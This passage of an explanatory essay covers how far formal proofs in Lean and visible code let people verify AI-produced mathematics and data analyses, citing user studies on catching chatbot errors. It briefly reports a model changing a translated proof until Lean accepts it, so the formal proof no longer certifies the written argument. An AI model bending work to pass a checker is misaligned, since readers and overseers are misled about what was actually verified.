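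This mistake makes the statement too strong, so people notice it when they can't prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous because the proof still succeeds, as it did with the empty-list program.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of 290 results with code, Buzzard counts about 38 (13%) whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but the main result in its code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these cases covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had verified it.

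Reading the statement can be a large job. Axiom Math's system has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, which AI also wrote. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the most difficult definitions. He considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a badly wrong list of groups could not be proved complete.

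*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) points out that a model translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it, so the Lean proof doesn't show that the written one is correct. According to the paper, this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. If the formal theorem is stated correctly, it is still true, but the reader can't be sure that the written proof explains why.

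Bastounis and colleagues prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. No method can therefore translate such prose correctly every time. The proof doesn't measure how often models mistranslate ordinary statements.

### A statement that experts already agreed on

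The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how much easier it is to trust a proof when the statement being proved is short and familiar. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a puzzle with n variables that can each be true or false. Each condition requires at least one of three things to hold, for example "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to decide whether any choice of values meets every condition. Trying all the choices takes about 2ⁿ steps.

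In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured that there is a number c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) steps. Refuting this would require algorithms that take fewer than 2^(cn) steps for every positive c, however small, once n is large enough.

OpenAI's model found one in October 2026. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, its exponent is proportional to

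n · (log log n) / √(log n)

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any positive c. OpenAI also released a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound, which still refutes the hypothesis.

A complexity theorist can compare the Lean statement with the conjecture without reading the proof. The definitions of a formula and a solution are standard. The definition of running time needs more care, because counting an enormous calculation as one step would make the theorem easy to prove and worthless. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, checked the statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound. He didn't judge the proof and didn't need to, since the checker verifies it.

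Szeider also calculated that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which is far more than any computer could store. So the theorem is true and important to theorists, but it won't help anyone solve a scheduling problem faster. A company that asked for a faster scheduler and received this algorithm would not have what it asked for, even though the proof is correct.

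Formalizing a proof in Lean can require authors to spell out details that they skip on paper. In *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a short classic proof in which one inequality fails for very small inputs, so those inputs need separate treatment. Claude could formalize that part without much trouble. The very complicated part was showing that a computer can combine some strings of bits in a reasonable time, a step so obvious that Fortnow had never mentioned it.

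### A question about the bakery's earnings

In the bakery example, a formal specification for the March earnings from the three shops might be that the total equals the sum, over all deliveries, of the number of loaves multiplied by the shop's price. The program does almost the same calculation. If the person or model writing the specification has no information about Hill's refund, the proof will succeed but the total will still be too high.

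Theorists had studied the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 27 years before anyone refuted it. For the bakery, only the owner and perhaps an accountant know what "earned" should mean, and they probably can't read Dafny. They may also need the figure only once, which makes a specification hard to justify.

Verification can still catch some mistakes in such a program. A proof that the total counts each delivery once would need a precondition that each shop has only one price. Dafny can't verify that the real price table meets this condition, so the program would have to check the table when it reads the file. That check would also catch Mill's old price.

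### Objections from 1979 and 1988

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis attacked program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process rather than by deriving it from axioms. Colleagues read the proof, discuss it, simplify it and use the result in their own work, and they find mistakes as they do so. In their view, proofs about programs never go through this process because the proofs are long and tedious and nobody reads them. They also argued that the specification of a real program can be as complicated as the program.

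Their account of how mathematicians work holds up well. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits he gave up on fully understanding several famous proofs in his own field and trusted the authors and other readers. But his admission is also a reason not to rely on the social process alone, since a theorem that everyone uses may have had only a few careful readers.

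The usual reply is that a machine can check the tedious steps, so people only need to examine the checker and the statement. People do examine both. Thousands of proofs pass through the same kernel, and people compete to break it. The effort required was once a good reason not to produce machine-checked proofs, but Bernstein (2025) uses case studies in *Papers with computer-checked proofs* to argue that including them is often practical.

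A person can check a proof without understanding it. Fortnow recalls that as a student he verified every step of a manuscript but couldn't tell his adviser the idea behind it. After the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs of the result that people could learn from. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" until he has studied the proof himself. That is fair, but someone who runs the checker and reads the statement relies on authority much less than someone who trusts a model's answer.

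The 1979 objection is strongest for everyday programs. No community of experts will read the bakery's specification, however many people have tested Dafny.

James Fetzer made a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof can be about a program as text with precisely defined rules, but the user relies on a physical machine running that program, and no proof can guarantee how a physical object will behave. Memory can fail, and a compiler can translate the program wrongly.

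Many computer scientists replied angrily that nobody had claimed otherwise. Engineers face the same limit when they use mathematics to design bridges, but they still do the calculations. Proofs can also cover more of the system than they did in 1988. CompCert, a C compiler, comes with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code specifies. Such proofs still assume that the hardware works correctly, and the checker runs on hardware too. Lean's most cautious setting therefore includes a version of the kernel that stops when it detects corrupted memory, which could otherwise produce a wrong verdict without warning.

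## What people can check when they are shown the code

Few answers come with a proof, but a user can often open the program behind an answer, read it and run it again. This makes an answer more trustworthy only if the user:

- sees the program,
- can read it,
- knows the data and what the question meant, and
- takes the time to check.

Someone who meets all four conditions can find the minus sign in the bakery program within seconds.

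Even seeing the code can take some work. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, reproduce a chat in which Google's Gemini analysed visits to an online shop by South African mobile users. Gemini reported that 31.3% of users left between putting something in a cart and starting to check out. The code was behind a "Show code" button. One piece calculated that 67.3% of users had put something in a cart, and another calculated that 36% had reached the checkout and subtracted this from the 67.3%. The 31.3% is therefore a share of all these users, and the share of those with something in their cart who left is 46.5%.

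### Trust and reliance

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a choice about what to do. Reliance is appropriate when people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Suppose an assistant gives the bakery's owner 100 figures, 80 of them right. An owner who uses them all puts 20 wrong figures in the books. An owner who rejects 15 of the wrong figures and 5 of the right ones relies on the assistant less but more appropriately.

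*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) recommends considering reliance separately from trust, because someone can trust a system highly without having assessed its advice. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how far participants followed the AI's recommendations. Participants who used the underlying evidence tended to trust the AI less, and one wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A finding that visible code raises trust therefore doesn't show that people check more or decide better.

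### What running the program again shows

One claim that Law and colleagues used in an experiment was that email brings in about 45% of an online shop's traffic from people aged 45 to 70. The program behind it had left out the age filter, so 45% was the share for all ages. In Python, the mistake could look like this:

```python
print(visits["source"].value_counts(normalize=True))
```

The correct version selects the right visits first:

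```python
older = visits[visits["age"].between(45, 70)]
print(older["source"].value_counts(normalize=True))
```

The first program prints 45% for email every time it runs. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) points out that even a result from buggy code counts as reproducible if "reproducible" means only that the same code and data give the same result.

Rerunning the program on a fresh machine can expose a value left over from earlier code, or a number that the model reported without computing it.

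*Reproducible Research Can Still Be Wrong* (2015) cites the critique of a 2010 study of government debt and growth by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. A formula in their spreadsheet left five countries out of an average, and recalculating the spreadsheet would have given the same average every time. Thomas Herndon, Michael Ash and Robert Pollin found the omission after they failed to reproduce the results from the data and obtained the original file. Access to the spreadsheet mattered a great deal, but only because someone who knew the data read it closely.

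### An experiment with right and wrong claims

There is little evidence on whether seeing the code helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. The most direct test is the second of two experiments by Law and colleagues. Ninety people whose work involved data analysis rated ten claims about the online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third saw only the claims. Another third also saw the Python code and its printed output, and the rest saw a panel with the steps and results behind each claim.

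Four of the ten claims were wrong. Two came from programs that lacked a filter. The other two misreported correct results, and one of them gave a ratio of 1,844 as "over 2,000".

| Average rating | Claims only | With code | With steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct claims | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| Wrong claims | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |
| The chatbot's overall reliability | 1.37 | 1.80 | 0.77 |

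People who saw only the claims rated the wrong ones slightly higher than the correct ones. Seeing the code helped considerably, raising ratings of correct claims and lowering ratings of wrong ones. But people who saw the code still gave the wrong claims an average rating of 0.03, which means that on average they neither believed nor rejected them. They also thought the chatbot was fairly reliable, although four of its ten claims were wrong.

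The average may hide a difference between the two kinds of error. A reader could catch "over 2,000" by comparing it with the printed output, without reading any code. That comparison wouldn't reveal a missing filter, because the program's output would still match the claim. One participant in the code group considered the insights accurate because the facts "mostly matched the code outputs and calculations". Law and colleagues don't give separate ratings for the two kinds, so this explanation is a guess.

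The much lower rating in the last column is weak evidence on whether steps are easier to check than code, because the researchers marked the wrong claims and faulty steps in red for that group. Participants mainly had to believe the marking. In the first experiment, where every claim was correct and nothing was marked, code and steps did about equally well (2.44 and 2.55). Both experiments also measured opinions about accuracy, not what people would do with the claims.

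### Reading the program

Many people who use assistants to analyse data can't program. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested whether such people can find flaws in a plain-language account of a program. Ten marketing and sales professionals read accounts of eight analyses. The researchers had checked these accounts against the code. Every task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes, and the three best participants earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 payment.

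The participants did not consistently find any of the flaws, and each of them missed some that were serious enough to cause a bad decision. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. Participants were also better at spotting faulty logic than missing steps, so an error like the missing age filter may be harder to spot.

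People who work with formulas don't necessarily check them. In the user study for *TableTalk* (2025), a tool that helps people build spreadsheets, participants did very little testing with either of the two tools compared. Evaluators later found formula errors in spreadsheets made with both.

Code may not be the best format even for people who can follow it. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked solutions to school word problems in one of four formats. The table shows how often they judged a solution correctly and how often they found the faulty step.

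| Format | Correct judgment | Found the faulty step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Interactive code-like steps | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% |

Nine in ten solutions were wrong, so a student who rejected them all would have scored 90% in the first column, higher than any group. The second column is therefore more informative. The code-like format scored 14 points higher than plain text but less than one point higher than interactive text, so most of its benefit probably came from colours, summaries and a clearer layout.

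### Knowing the data and the question

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2023) watched 22 professional analysts check work by OpenAI's Code Interpreter. The analysts could consult the code, a plain-language explanation, and the original, intermediate and final tables. They usually began by asking what the AI had done. Once they noticed a problem, they often turned to the data to see whether the result made sense.

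The researchers recorded 52 checks, 39 of them on faulty analyses. Their list of each analyst's steps shows that analysts noticed a possible problem in 28 of the 39 faulty analyses and in 6 of the 13 correct ones. For the other 11 faulty analyses, the researchers did not record the analyst noticing anything. Conditions for checking were good, because the analysts had a detailed description of the goal and had practised on an example with a deliberate error.

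People could catch some errors only if they knew the subject or looked at the data. One task asked for the five best-rated Nivea products, and the program left out a separate brand, "Nivea Men". The code was easy to read but didn't show that this brand existed. One analyst found it by looking through the tables. In a task about Bollywood films, another analyst became suspicious because the results included *Jurassic World*.

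Several analysts who knew little Python were able to check the AI's steps by comparing them with how they would have done the work in SQL, a database language. But reading the AI's explanation and code can also mislead people. One analyst used them to work out what the result should be, found that it matched, and wrongly accepted it.

Even experts can miss errors in an AI's work. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026) describes a biologist who noticed unusually large cells in an agent's output and attributed them to the type of tissue, when the agent had used an unsuitable method to find the cells' edges. The paper also cites a study in which 28 pathology experts gave more weight to an AI's wrong estimates when those estimates agreed with their own initial mistakes.

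### Taking the time

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. Experiments reviewed in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) found that explanations can make people rely on an AI more, whether or not it is right, and that people also rely on it more when checking it takes more effort. Code that takes an hour to read may therefore reassure people without leading them to check anything.

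Checking suggestions is already a large part of working with a coding assistant. Hugie and colleagues cite a study in which 21 programmers spent 22.4% of their time thinking about and verifying suggestions from GitHub's Copilot.

In one study, ten biologists analysed their own tissue images with Claude Science, Anthropic's tool for scientific analysis. The researchers recorded participants using an image to check the work 101 times and using code 31 times. Two participants never consulted the code. More than half of the recorded inspections were brief glances.

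The biologists had good reason to prefer images, because an image shows whether the computed outlines follow the actual cells. All ten rated an explanation and code as not enough to trust a result they couldn't see. But getting a useful view could be slow. After the first failed attempt, one participant needed another 24 minutes to open the agent's result in a familiar image viewer. The study didn't measure how many errors the participants caught.

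### Four ways to present the same program

The missing age filter shows how much depends on what the user sees:

| What the user sees | How the missing filter appears | What else it helps to reveal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw code | No line mentions age | Wrong signs, suppressed errors |
| Plain-language restatement | "Calculates each source's share of all visits" | Wrong measure, wrong order of steps |
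| Intermediate table | The table includes people under 45 and over 70 | Duplicates, missing values, unexpected categories |
| List of assumptions | Probably not at all | Deliberate choices, such as how to treat unsold loaves |

Raw code is the most complete record, but the reader has to notice when something is missing. A restatement makes the omission easier to see if it describes the code rather than the model's plan. In the Bollywood task, the AI mentioned films with bad budget figures but didn't exclude them from its calculation.

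An intermediate table doesn't depend on the model's description, and anyone who looks at the age column can see the problem. *Co-audit* (2023) describes ColDeco, a spreadsheet tool that uses this approach. It splits a generated formula into helper columns with plain-language descriptions and groups the rows that the formula handles the same way. For a formula that builds people's initials, this could draw attention to people without a middle name.

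A list of assumptions helps when the model identifies the choices it has made. A model that omitted the age filter by mistake is unlikely to list "I included all ages". Virk and Liu tested a similar approach with 18 new participants by showing two alternatives to each of the AI's decisions. When the account was only divided into clear steps, eight of nine participants noticed that the AI had tested just one price. When the alternatives were added, four of nine noticed, although alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks. Many of the alternatives were too technical for the participants to judge.

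Without any of these aids, according to *SQLucid* (2024), someone who doesn't know SQL can check a database query only by judging whether its result looks reasonable. The 45% result looks reasonable even though the query is missing a filter. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) found that explanations and examples helped non-experts more than experts, and were more useful for finding errors than for repairing them. In this example, finding the error is harder than fixing it, because a user who notices the missing filter can ask the model to include only people aged 45 to 70.
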